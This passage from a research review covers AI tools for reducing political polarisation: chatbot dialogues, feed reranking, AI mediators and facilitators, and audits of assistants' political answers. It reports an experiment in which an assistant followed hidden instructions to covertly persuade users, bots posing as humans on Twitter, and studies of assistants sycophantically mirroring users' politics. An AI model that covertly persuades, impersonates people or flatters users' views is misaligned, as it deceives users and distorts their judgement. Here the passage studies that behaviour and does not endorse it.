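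The app used by Combs and colleagues allows a rough test of whether surprise is necessary. It falsely told some people that their partner belonged to their own party. Disagreement should be more surprising from an apparent ally than from a known opponent, yet the combined index fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.26 and 0.25 SD. The groups were too small for a precise comparison, but the result gives no sign that surprise was necessary.

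The best experimental evidence supports listening as the explanation, because Hruschka and Appel varied the chatbot's manner but not the side it argued for. Combs and colleagues also found that people with more civil partners became less polarised, although partners may be more civil to people who are already open-minded. Friendliness alone is not enough, since the cats-and-dogs chatbot was about as friendly as the simulated Republican in the third study but did not improve Democrats' view of Republicans. A considerate manner may instead help people take in information about the other side, and an experiment that varied both the manner and the information could measure how much each contributes.

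The least tested explanation is that talking to a chatbot carries no social risk, because nobody is there to judge the user. The first study by Lira Luttges and colleagues shows that people are less reluctant to talk with an AI opponent than a human one, but it does not show that this is why they warm to the other party afterwards. Santoro and Broockman measured anxiety during their human conversations and found no evidence that it explained the results.

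To test this directly, researchers could give everyone the same written conversation with the same AI, but tell some of them that their partner was a person. If people warmed more when they knew it was an AI, the lack of social risk would be an advantage. If they warmed equally, the main advantages of chatbots would be that they are easier to provide and that people are less inclined to avoid them. Researchers would have to deceive some participants and tell them the truth afterwards.

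## Whether the effects last and whether they occur in everyday use

An effect found in an experiment may not occur in society at large, either because it fades or because people rarely have the kind of conversation that produced it unless researchers pay them.

### How quickly warmth fades

In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies. On average, the treatments reduced hostility towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Three quarters of this improvement disappeared within a week, and almost all of it within two weeks. Dartmouth compares the average reduction with a 7% rise in partisan animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections, so the average treatment would not undo that rise even if its effect lasted.

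The warmth from chatbot conversations seems to fade about as fast. In the last study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, only about 11% of it remained after a week. The thermometer may exaggerate this loss because many participants gave ratings near zero, leaving little room for small differences to show. When the researchers compared people's ranks instead of their scores, about 21% of the effect remained.

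Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood also ran two experiments to test whether more treatment would help. In one, with 3,500 respondents, some people received several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, some received repeated treatments as "booster shots". Neither approach made the reduction in hostility substantially larger or longer-lasting.

Simple arithmetic suggests why boosters might disappoint even if every dose works. Suppose each dose adds 5.4 points of warmth and a quarter of the accumulated warmth survives each week. With one dose a week, the effect immediately after a dose can never exceed

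5.4 / (1 − 0.25) = 7.2 points,

and it falls to 1.8 points before the next. Weekly repetition therefore gains at most 1.8 points over a single dose. If ratings vary as much as they did among the Democrats who talked with a simulated Republican (an SD of about 21), an experiment would need some 2,100 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting that gain, unless it adjusted for their earlier ratings.

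*Dynamic Persuasion* urges similar caution about partisan media. In its three studies, the effect of a short article or video could last up to a week, but the results implied that an experiment large enough to detect accumulation over several doses would be very hard to run. The booster experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from repetition, but weaker evidence against a small one.

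The result of this calculation depends heavily on the time between conversations. If people had one every day, and each had as strong an effect as the first, the gain would level off at about 30 points. That is far too optimistic, since a Democrat would probably learn less from a tenth conversation with a simulated Republican than from the first. But a chatbot is one of the few treatments that people could use every day, and nobody has yet tested whether daily conversations keep partisans warmer toward the other party.

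Researchers also disagree about why the warmth fades. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood blame politicians and media that keep rewarding outrage. Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, doubts that the treatments change lasting attitudes at all. He cites research in which people's attitudes stay close to stable personal baselines, and thinks a treatment just brings certain considerations to mind while someone fills in the survey. Researchers could test the two explanations by paying some participants to avoid political news after the treatment. These participants should stay warm for longer than the others if politicians and media cause the fading, but cool just as quickly if Keskintürk is right.

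### Why conspiracy dialogues seem to last longer

Changes in conspiracy beliefs have proved more durable. The dialogues that still had an effect after two months come from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). GPT-4 Turbo answered the particular evidence that each of 2,190 believers gave, and belief fell by about 20%. (In September 2026 the study's public data archive gained a set of correction data, and its abstract now counts 2,044 believers in the main analyses, so readers should treat the 2024 figures with some care.)

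Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs failed because the evidence was not compelling enough or did not address people's own reasons. This could also help explain why the effect lasts. Someone who learns that her main piece of evidence is false has little reason to rely on it again, and she is unlikely to hear new arguments about the moon landings regularly, whereas a partisan hears new complaints about the other party all the time. A feeling thermometer also measures overall feeling, which can change with the week's news even if the person remembers everything the chatbot told her.

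A pilot by Velez and colleagues offers some support for this distinction between facts and feelings. For about a week, some participants used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while others used one that gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss the subject. On a five-question index, the first group's views moved 0.17 SD towards the chatbot's position. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after nine weeks. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower after eight weeks, whereas the effect on a broader judgement, whether social media does more good than harm, was no longer clear after three weeks. That second effect was small from the start, so the comparison is rough.

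Effects on outcomes other than factual beliefs can also last. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.41 SD two weeks later, with no detectable decline. The data don't rule out a loss of almost half the effect, but even that would be a much slower decline than is usual for effects on warmth. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, too, the only change still clear after four weeks was in how people saw their own party's position. A depolarising chatbot might therefore change what people believe about their opponents, or how certain they are of their own views, for longer than it changes how warmly they feel.

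The durable conspiracy results may also overstate how much people's beliefs changed. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that participants in the original procedure rated an AI-written summary of their theory, which often included the evidence they had cited. Suppose a man believes that the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave. After the chatbot explains the flag, he may give a lower rating to "The landing was faked, as the waving flag shows" but still think that the landing was faked. His rating could stay lower for years even if he never gives up the theory.

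Changes in policy opinions also fade, but apparently more slowly than changes in warmth. In the UK experiments with 19 models, more than a third of the change remained after a month, though in the later contest with expert persuaders little remained after a median of ten months. In that contest's fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues invited people to make a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation and found no remaining effect of the AI. Two months of follow-up cannot show whether changes in conspiracy beliefs would last any better over such periods.

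### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Even a lasting effect would matter little if people never had the conversations that produce it. To measure how much a chatbot persuades people in everyday use, Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, much like ChatGPT or Claude. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. To familiarise participants with the assistant before the experiment, the researchers had them use it for four weeks and paid them for weekly tasks such as planning a trip.

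In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The assistant was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on a related subject, such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. In the final survey, after eight weeks, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn. All participants could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

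The researchers chose basic income to give the hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and many everyday subjects lead to it. The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the persuasion, but after five weeks only a third had.

For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered at least one mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching this share without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks. Overall, the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

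Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions towards the side the assistant argued by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

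### How much of the gap low exposure explains

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% of the covert group who never encountered the topic. If being assigned to the group could change opinions only through exposure, the effect per exposed person was

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD.

The assumption would fail if, for example, the hidden instruction also influenced answers about the economy that never mentioned basic income. Some of the 0.034 would then come from people counted as unexposed, and the division would overstate the effect of exposure.

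Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting people as exposed only if they heard the assistant argue its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per exposed person. On either definition, if everyone had been exposed and had responded in the same way, the covert effect would have risen from 0.034 to 0.06 or 0.07 SD. The open conversation's effect was 0.36 SD, five or six times as large, so incomplete exposure explains at most about a tenth of the difference between the two.

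The covert mentions were weak. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in each covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and the user had come to talk about something else. When the assistant argued against basic income, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits first. More mentions did not seem to increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most opportunities to mention basic income later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

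Timing probably explains some of the rest. People answered the survey straight after the open conversation, whereas many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old. Among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD. It was 0.087 SD when openings from the whole final week were included. Users chose when to discuss such subjects, so the comparison is not randomised, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of each mention faded within days.

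The effect of the open conversation might have faded as well. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The study therefore can't show how much of the 0.36 SD effect would have remained. A demand effect may also have inflated that figure, since people answered the same questions immediately before and after a chat that was plainly trying to persuade them.

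The choice of models is unlikely to be the cause, because in a separate test the same two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation about it. Secrecy does not seem to prevent persuasion either, since the hidden instruction in the social media pilot had a clear effect once people were discussing the subject. The main difficulty seems to be getting people to have a proper conversation about the topic.

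### What carries over to depolarising assistants

We can only infer what the experiment implies for depolarisation, because it concerned a policy that few people argue about and did not measure hostility between parties. The finding that probably applies best is that relevant conversations are rare, since this depends on how people use assistants. Only 0.3% of conversations on the platform were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. An assistant that described the other side's views only when such topics came up would rarely do so.

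It would have more chances if it responded to a wider range of subjects. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while 0.5% concerned elections or voting. With an average user who has ten conversations a week, it would have a chance about every two weeks instead of every 20. But few users discuss politics at the average rate, and those who discuss it most would receive most of the mentions.

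It is harder to predict how much each mention would achieve. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, and a person's feelings towards a party she has opposed for decades are probably harder to change than her opinion on basic income. However, a depolarising assistant may not need to win an argument. It can tell a Democrat in one sentence that the average Republican moderately supports buying environmentally friendly products. If mistaken beliefs about opponents are part of the problem, even mentioning such a fact in passing could help, but no trial has tested this in everyday use.

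Users may also notice and object. Compared with users who had an ordinary assistant, the covert group was 0.13 SD more likely to think that the platform was trying to persuade them and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, although they did not clearly use it less during the study. An assistant that regularly spoke favourably of the other party might arouse at least as much suspicion, especially among the partisans it was meant to reach.

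### Who would use an open tool

A supporter of AI conversation could reply that none of this applies to a tool that is open about its purpose. People would use it because they wanted to hear from the other side, so the topic would not have to come up by chance. They would have a full conversation, like the one that moved opinions by 0.36 SD, and could return whenever they liked. Lira Luttges and colleagues make this case for their simulated opponents. They also found that people with moderate and extreme politics alike were less averse to a chatbot than to a human opponent, so such a tool might reach even the strongest partisans.

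But people may prefer talking to a chatbot over a human opponent and still not want to talk to either. The alternative in that study was thinking about their own death, whereas someone with a phone has much more pleasant options.

Few people joined the basic income experiment, and they were not typical of those invited, even though participants were paid to use a general-purpose assistant. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand (4,423) enrolled, though many of the others presumably never read the email. Democrats made up 43% of the people invited and 52% of those in the experiment, while the Republican share fell from 26% to 16%. The share who had voted in 2022 rose from 46% to 61%. A tool advertised as offering conversations with political opponents might attract an even less typical group.

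A hypothetical forum of 1,000 members shows how much this could matter. Half are strongly hostile to the other party, and a conversation with the chatbot would warm them by 10 points. The other half are mildly hostile and would warm by 2. A paid trial in which everyone takes part would find an average effect of 6 points. If the forum simply offers the chatbot, perhaps 5% of the strongly hostile members and 20% of the mildly hostile ones try it. These 125 users gain 3.6 points on average, because most of them were only mildly hostile. The average gain across the whole forum is 0.45 points, and if three quarters of that disappears within a week, as in the meta-analysis, about 0.1 points remain.

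Invitations in the services people already use could raise these numbers. The news story and suggested topics on the experimental platform almost doubled the share of the covert group who encountered basic income in three weeks. But those users were paid to have ten conversations a week, so they had a reason to take up suggestions that others might ignore.

Regular use might keep the effects from fading, but it would worsen the selection problem. Fewer people will use such a tool every day than will try it once, and the daily users will probably be even more interested in hearing from the other side.

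## AI that changes feeds and group discussions

Unlike a chatbot, a new feed ranking or an AI agent in a discussion thread also affects people who would never seek out opposing views. Researchers have tested both, mostly in the United States.

### How researchers reorder a feed

Researchers can rarely change a platform's own algorithm, so they ask participants to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages. When a participant opens X, for example, the extension intercepts the posts that X selected and sends them to the researchers' server. A language model or similar classifier scores each post, and the server returns the posts in a new order. The feed looks ordinary but takes at least a second longer to load. To keep this delay from influencing the results, Stray and colleagues sent the control group's posts through the same server and returned them unchanged.

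A browser extension can only rearrange the posts it receives, often the first 50 or so, so researchers who want to add posts have to collect them in advance.

The scoring rule determines what the new feed rewards. Two of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used Perspective, a Google service that rates text for qualities such as compassion or insult. The ranking called Uprank Bridging ordered posts by *B*, their average score for six constructive qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used a different formula:

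score = *B* − ½*D* − ½*T*

*D* is the average score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and *T* is the average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose an angry but well-argued post scores 0.5 for *B*, 0.4 for *D* and 0.6 for *T*, while a calm personal story scores 0.4, 0 and 0. Uprank Bridging puts the angry post higher. Subtracting half of *D* and half of *T* lowers the angry post's score to 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0, and the story comes first.

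Classifiers can also measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance as well, but dropped the idea because the nuance classifier mostly picked up comment length.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) tested whether hostile posts make people colder towards the other party. They recruited 1,256 US users of X in the summer of 2024, all Democrats or Republicans with some politics in their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

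The study lasted ten days, and the extension began changing feeds after the third. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so this group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the user's own politics.

Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on the 100-point thermometer than their control group did. People who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with effects close to zero or above four points. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger and four points less sadness. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

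The results support the idea that conflict matters more than isolation, since cutting hostile posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, whereas cutting like-minded posts on Facebook had no detectable effect. Demand effects are an unlikely explanation, because 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. The researchers measured warmth only towards the other party. They stopped measuring it the day after the experiment, so they could not tell whether the change lasted.

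### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a longer trial on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They contacted more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to their usual feeds or to one of five rankings.

The two Perspective rankings only reordered posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defied political stereotypes, such as a liberal celebrity expressing doubts about immigration or a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Add News inserted posts on topics the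 user already saw, drawn from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combined the thermometer with questions about having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it grows in two and a half years in the United States. But that estimate is less certain than the index result, and the data are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of three points. The improvement came partly from people feeling less warm towards their own party, and the change in attitudes to the other party could by itself be due to chance.

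The rankings had no detectable effect on empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. With ten main outcomes, one or two small effects might appear by chance. The estimates for all five rankings point towards less polarisation, which is reassuring, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a control group.

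The table shows how each ranking compared with the usual feed. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
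| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Add News and the ranking that moved toxic posts down seem to have worked best, but the differences between rankings are small and could be due to chance. Diverse Approval, which relied most directly on bridging content, had the smallest estimated effect. This may be weak evidence against bridging, since the researchers did not systematically check whether the language model could predict what both sides would value.

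Add News resembled an automatic version of Levy's subscription offer and had an effect of similar size. It did not improve people's knowledge of current events, even though the researchers had designed it to. Levy's participants did not clearly learn new facts either.

It is also unclear which platform produced the effect. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the trial, the estimate was only 0.015 SD and could be due to chance. But when the researchers left out only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate stayed at 0.027 SD.

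### What users and platforms give up

People do not necessarily prefer a less hostile feed. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether, on each platform, they had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. On an index of these answers, user experience worsened by 0.038 SD. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to the feed. News can also be depressing, and posts that contradict people's assumptions may be unpleasant to read.

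Platforms also care about how long people stay. In the trial's headline results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X was roughly a tenth, since participants averaged about three minutes a day there on their computers. The paper presents these as effects of all five rankings, but they are almost identical to its results for the two Perspective rankings alone. The other three rankings started later, and the statistical model may have had no suitable control users for them. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a smaller rise on X, of 0.13 minutes, and a smaller fall on Facebook, of 0.29.

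Whether changing the ranking lowers engagement depends on the ranking and the platform. Moving toxic posts down reduced polarisation and increased time spent on X, with no clear harm to user experience, but it reduced time spent on Facebook. Diverse Approval cut time spent on X by about a sixth without clearly reducing polarisation. In the smaller study by Piccardi and colleagues, showing fewer hostile posts had no clear effect on time spent, reposts or likes.

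### Whether a platform-wide change would do more

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect from platform-wide adoption, partly because it would cover phones, which their extension could not. To join the trial, people had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Assuming the effect is proportional to the share of browsing that the ranking covers, the trial's effect of 0.027 SD would rise to 0.09 SD at full coverage if participants did 30% of their browsing on a computer, or to 0.054 SD if they did half. Even an effect of 0.09 SD would reverse only about a twelfth of the growth in American affective polarisation over 40 years.

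Users also influence each other. Suppose that when all of a user's friends become one point less hostile, what they post makes her *r* points less hostile. Her own posts then affect them in turn, so a direct effect *d* eventually grows:

total effect = *d* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.2, a direct effect of 0.09 SD grows to 0.11 SD, and at 0.5 it doubles to 0.18 SD. A tenfold increase would require an *r* of 0.9, which would mean that friends' posts almost entirely determine how people feel about the other party. The value of *r* is probably above zero, because less polarised users seem to share less polarising material, but the trial could not measure *r*.

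The most uncertain part of the argument is the claim that politicians and journalists would write more constructive posts. They might instead learn which words the classifier scores highly. If a platform had used the faulty nuance classifier, for example, it would have rewarded people for writing longer posts.

The effect does not seem to grow with time alone. The week-long change on X warmed people's feelings by 2.1 points, while several months of the other rankings narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5. The studies differ in many ways, and participants in the shorter one had to use X only in a browser, so the extension covered more of their activity. Still, the most likely benefit of a permanent ranking is slightly lower hostility for as long as it runs. An effect two or three times that found in the trial is plausible, but a much larger one would depend on changes in what people post that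 no trial of these rankings has yet measured.

### Rewriting what people say to each other

AI can also help people put their disagreements more considerately. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In half of the conversations, one partner had a GPT-3 assistant that intercepted some of their messages before they were sent and offered three alternatives. One restated the other person's point, another acknowledged that person's view as legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could choose or edit any of these, or send the original.

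Writers accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points better than people in unassisted conversations did, mainly on feeling respected and understood. The partners also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a measure of respect for people on the other side of the gun debate in general. Among partners in the longest conversations, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The writers did not find the conversation better, but their reciprocity rose almost as much as their partners'.

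Opinions on gun laws changed no more than in unassisted conversations, as the researchers wanted. Almost three months later, they found no remaining effect on respect or any other measure. The larger effect in long conversations is less certain, because only 44% of participants had a conversation of the planned length. The researchers compared them with people who had unassisted conversations of the same length, which is fair only if the assistant did not influence who stayed.

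Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, also found that how people argue affects the debate more than it affects opinions. They used a language model to vary the political messages that people in the United States and Britain responded to. Messages that combined better reasons, a more civil tone and a willingness to compromise made high-quality replies 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other views, but did not change their political attitudes. The writer's apparent party did not affect the quality of replies.

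General AI writing help may work less well than help designed for disagreement. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment with 680 Americans in groups of five. Some had AI tools that started conversations, suggested replies, commented on drafts or answered questions in a chat. Some of these tools led people to write more, but participants found the discussion worse and less authentic, and the quality of later human comments also fell.

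### Bots and summaries in public threads

An AI agent that posts publicly can reach people who have not asked for help, but it still needs a reason to post. In *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) tested this in early 2023 with 28,457 US Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. The researchers ran 28 bots with human names and photographs. When someone in the treatment groups posted about a subject such as a film or a baseball game, a bot replied with a relevant comment, a link to a news organisation's coverage of the subject and a suggestion to follow that organisation.

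After two weeks, users who had received a reply followed about 0.7 more news accounts than similar users in the control group, on top of an average of almost 14. This result covers only the 11,254 users whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could retrieve. The researchers found no clear effect on following across everyone assigned to receive replies. More than a third of the sample posted nothing on the chosen topics during the experiment, so the bots had no posts to reply to.

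The effects appeared mainly among people who already posted about politics. Users did not share more news or post more about politics, and the researchers did not measure hostility. The bots used GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, so a newer model might write more convincing replies. But it could still reply only after people posted, and it would probably still appeal most to those who already follow politics.

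Summaries avoid part of this problem because they can appear at the top of any thread. In two experiments on simulated social media, Heseltine and colleagues found that AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. But people engaged less with the threads, perhaps because they had already learned what they wanted to know from the summary. Their comments also became more similar to the summaries, so if a summary leaves out an argument, later commenters may leave it out too.

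The form of a summary may matter as well. In an experiment with 144 people, reported in *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) compared written summaries of a discussion with percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed. They conclude that AI summaries can steer readers' opinions. On a partisan forum, a prominently displayed percentage such as "80% disagree" might make the minority feel unwelcome, even if the count is correct.

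### Mediators and facilitators in groups

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
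2. A language model drafts a number of statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that the group will see.
5. The members vote, criticise the winning statement, and receive revised versions to vote on.

The AI mediation experiments had 5,734 participants in Britain, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Issue polarisation within the groups was also lower afterwards, but this does not show that members disliked each other less. The members exchanged no messages with each other, so the results are weak evidence of how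 the AI would perform in a live argument.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, can override a minority to please a slight majority. Suppose three members of a group of five rank statement A first, B second and C last, while the other two rank C first, B second and A last. A wins because a majority prefers it to each alternative, although two people like it least and everyone could have accepted B. The voting rule does not guarantee that the winning statement will reflect minority views, although the statements in the 2024 experiments did, and gave those views more than proportional weight after the round of criticism.

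Critics also question the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that designing discussions to produce it may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation. People who disagree about abortion might understand each other better after a good discussion and still have no common statement they could honestly sign.

Newer experiments put an AI into the conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed how to divide real donations between charities, in groups of three and for up to five minutes at a time. In the larger of the two studies, with 675 people, some rounds had an AI facilitator and others had none. The facilitators did not clearly help groups agree, but participants preferred having one. They most often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although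 participation was no more equal with a facilitator than without one.

The facilitators also changed some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions that produced these shifts. This analysis was unplanned, and choosing between charities is much less divisive than choosing between parties. Even so, a forum's owner should check whether an apparently neutral facilitator moves the group towards one side, because its popularity with members is not evidence of neutrality.

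Facilitators seem more useful when a question has a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best of several candidates. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% chose correctly, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) suggests a reason, as groups with its AI facilitator shared more of the facts they had. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, for instance to invite someone quiet to speak, compared with 25% for human facilitators. An AI facilitator could therefore help a forum establish what a bill contains, but it is less likely to settle whether the bill is good, since people can share all the facts and still want different things.

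*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If scepticism is more common in one party, using an AI facilitator could leave that party underrepresented in the discussion.

### Who talks to whom

A forum can become more polite while its Democrats still reply only to other Democrats. To check for this, researchers have to record who talks to whom, which few of the studies above did.

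| Study | Conversation quality | Attitudes | Who talks to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | No | Out-party warmth | No |
| Stray and colleagues | No | Affective polarisation, empathy, support for violence | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Ratings by participants | Respect for opponents, views on gun laws | No, the researchers chose the pairs |
| Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues | Quality of replies | Openness, political attitudes | No |
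| Heseltine and colleagues | Quality of comments | Not a main outcome | No |
| Askari and colleagues | No | No | Only which news accounts people followed |
| Habermas Machine | Ratings of statements | Positions on the issue | No, members did not talk |
| Parisi and colleagues | Participation, perceived inclusion | Preferred donations | No, the groups were fixed |

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, tested how AI writing suggestions affect which discussion groups people choose. They divided 557 people into 60 sessions, and in each session small groups discussed a controversial political topic for three minutes at a time. After each of four rounds, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that helped people express their own opinion.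 In others, its suggestions also took account of the rest of the group's views and aimed at mutual understanding. Control participants wrote without help.

The researchers measured how strongly people with similar opinions clustered together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clustering fell by 0.135 over the four rounds when suggestions took the whole group into account, while in the control group it stayed the same or rose slightly. Suggestions that only helped people express themselves did not clearly change clustering, but the average opinions of different groups moved further apart in those sessions than in the control sessions.

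Hardly anyone changed their opinion. About a third of participants switched groups after each round, with or without AI help, but those with and without it differed in which groups they chose. People who wrote more, and more warmly, tended to end up among people who disagreed with them. This suggests that tone explains the mixing, although the researchers did not vary tone separately from the other features of the AI's suggestions.

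Participants sent 96% of the AI suggestions they used without editing them, so they may have been drawn partly to the politeness of the AI's wording rather than to each other's. The study also grouped people by opinion, not by party, and did not measure hostility. The participants were strangers who could change groups without losing anything. Members of an established forum have friends and reputations there, so they would probably regroup more slowly.

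## Whether AI assistants repeat users' own politics back to them

An assistant could repeat its user's politics because it is sycophantic, because it draws on stored information about the user, or because the user chose an assistant whose answers already matched their views. Researchers have found some evidence for all three, but they have more often measured what assistants write than how the answers affect people.

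### Agreement within a conversation

In 2024, Nehring and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested agreed with opinionated messages about three times as often as they disagreed. Those models are now obsolete, and the behaviour of newer ones varies by company and topic.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned position over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 stated a position to nearly every user. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, compared with 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing.

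The other systems mostly declined to take a side, and Google's Gemma 4 always declined. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. When Grok 4.3 took a position, it gave strongly conservative users strongly anti-abortion answers and strongly liberal users answers slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint.

All six systems readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that developers chose to make them restrained on politics. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user firm answers. Mirroring therefore seems to be more of a problem on questions without a widely accepted answer. Mirroring can also change with an update, as the older Grok 3 had accommodated liberals as well as conservatives on abortion.

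*AI Pandering* (2026) reports more widespread mirroring. Language models played users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without stating their ideology outright. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to users with different politics. The mirroring was strongest for users with extreme views, so the overall rate depends on how many such users the researchers simulated.

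### What memory adds

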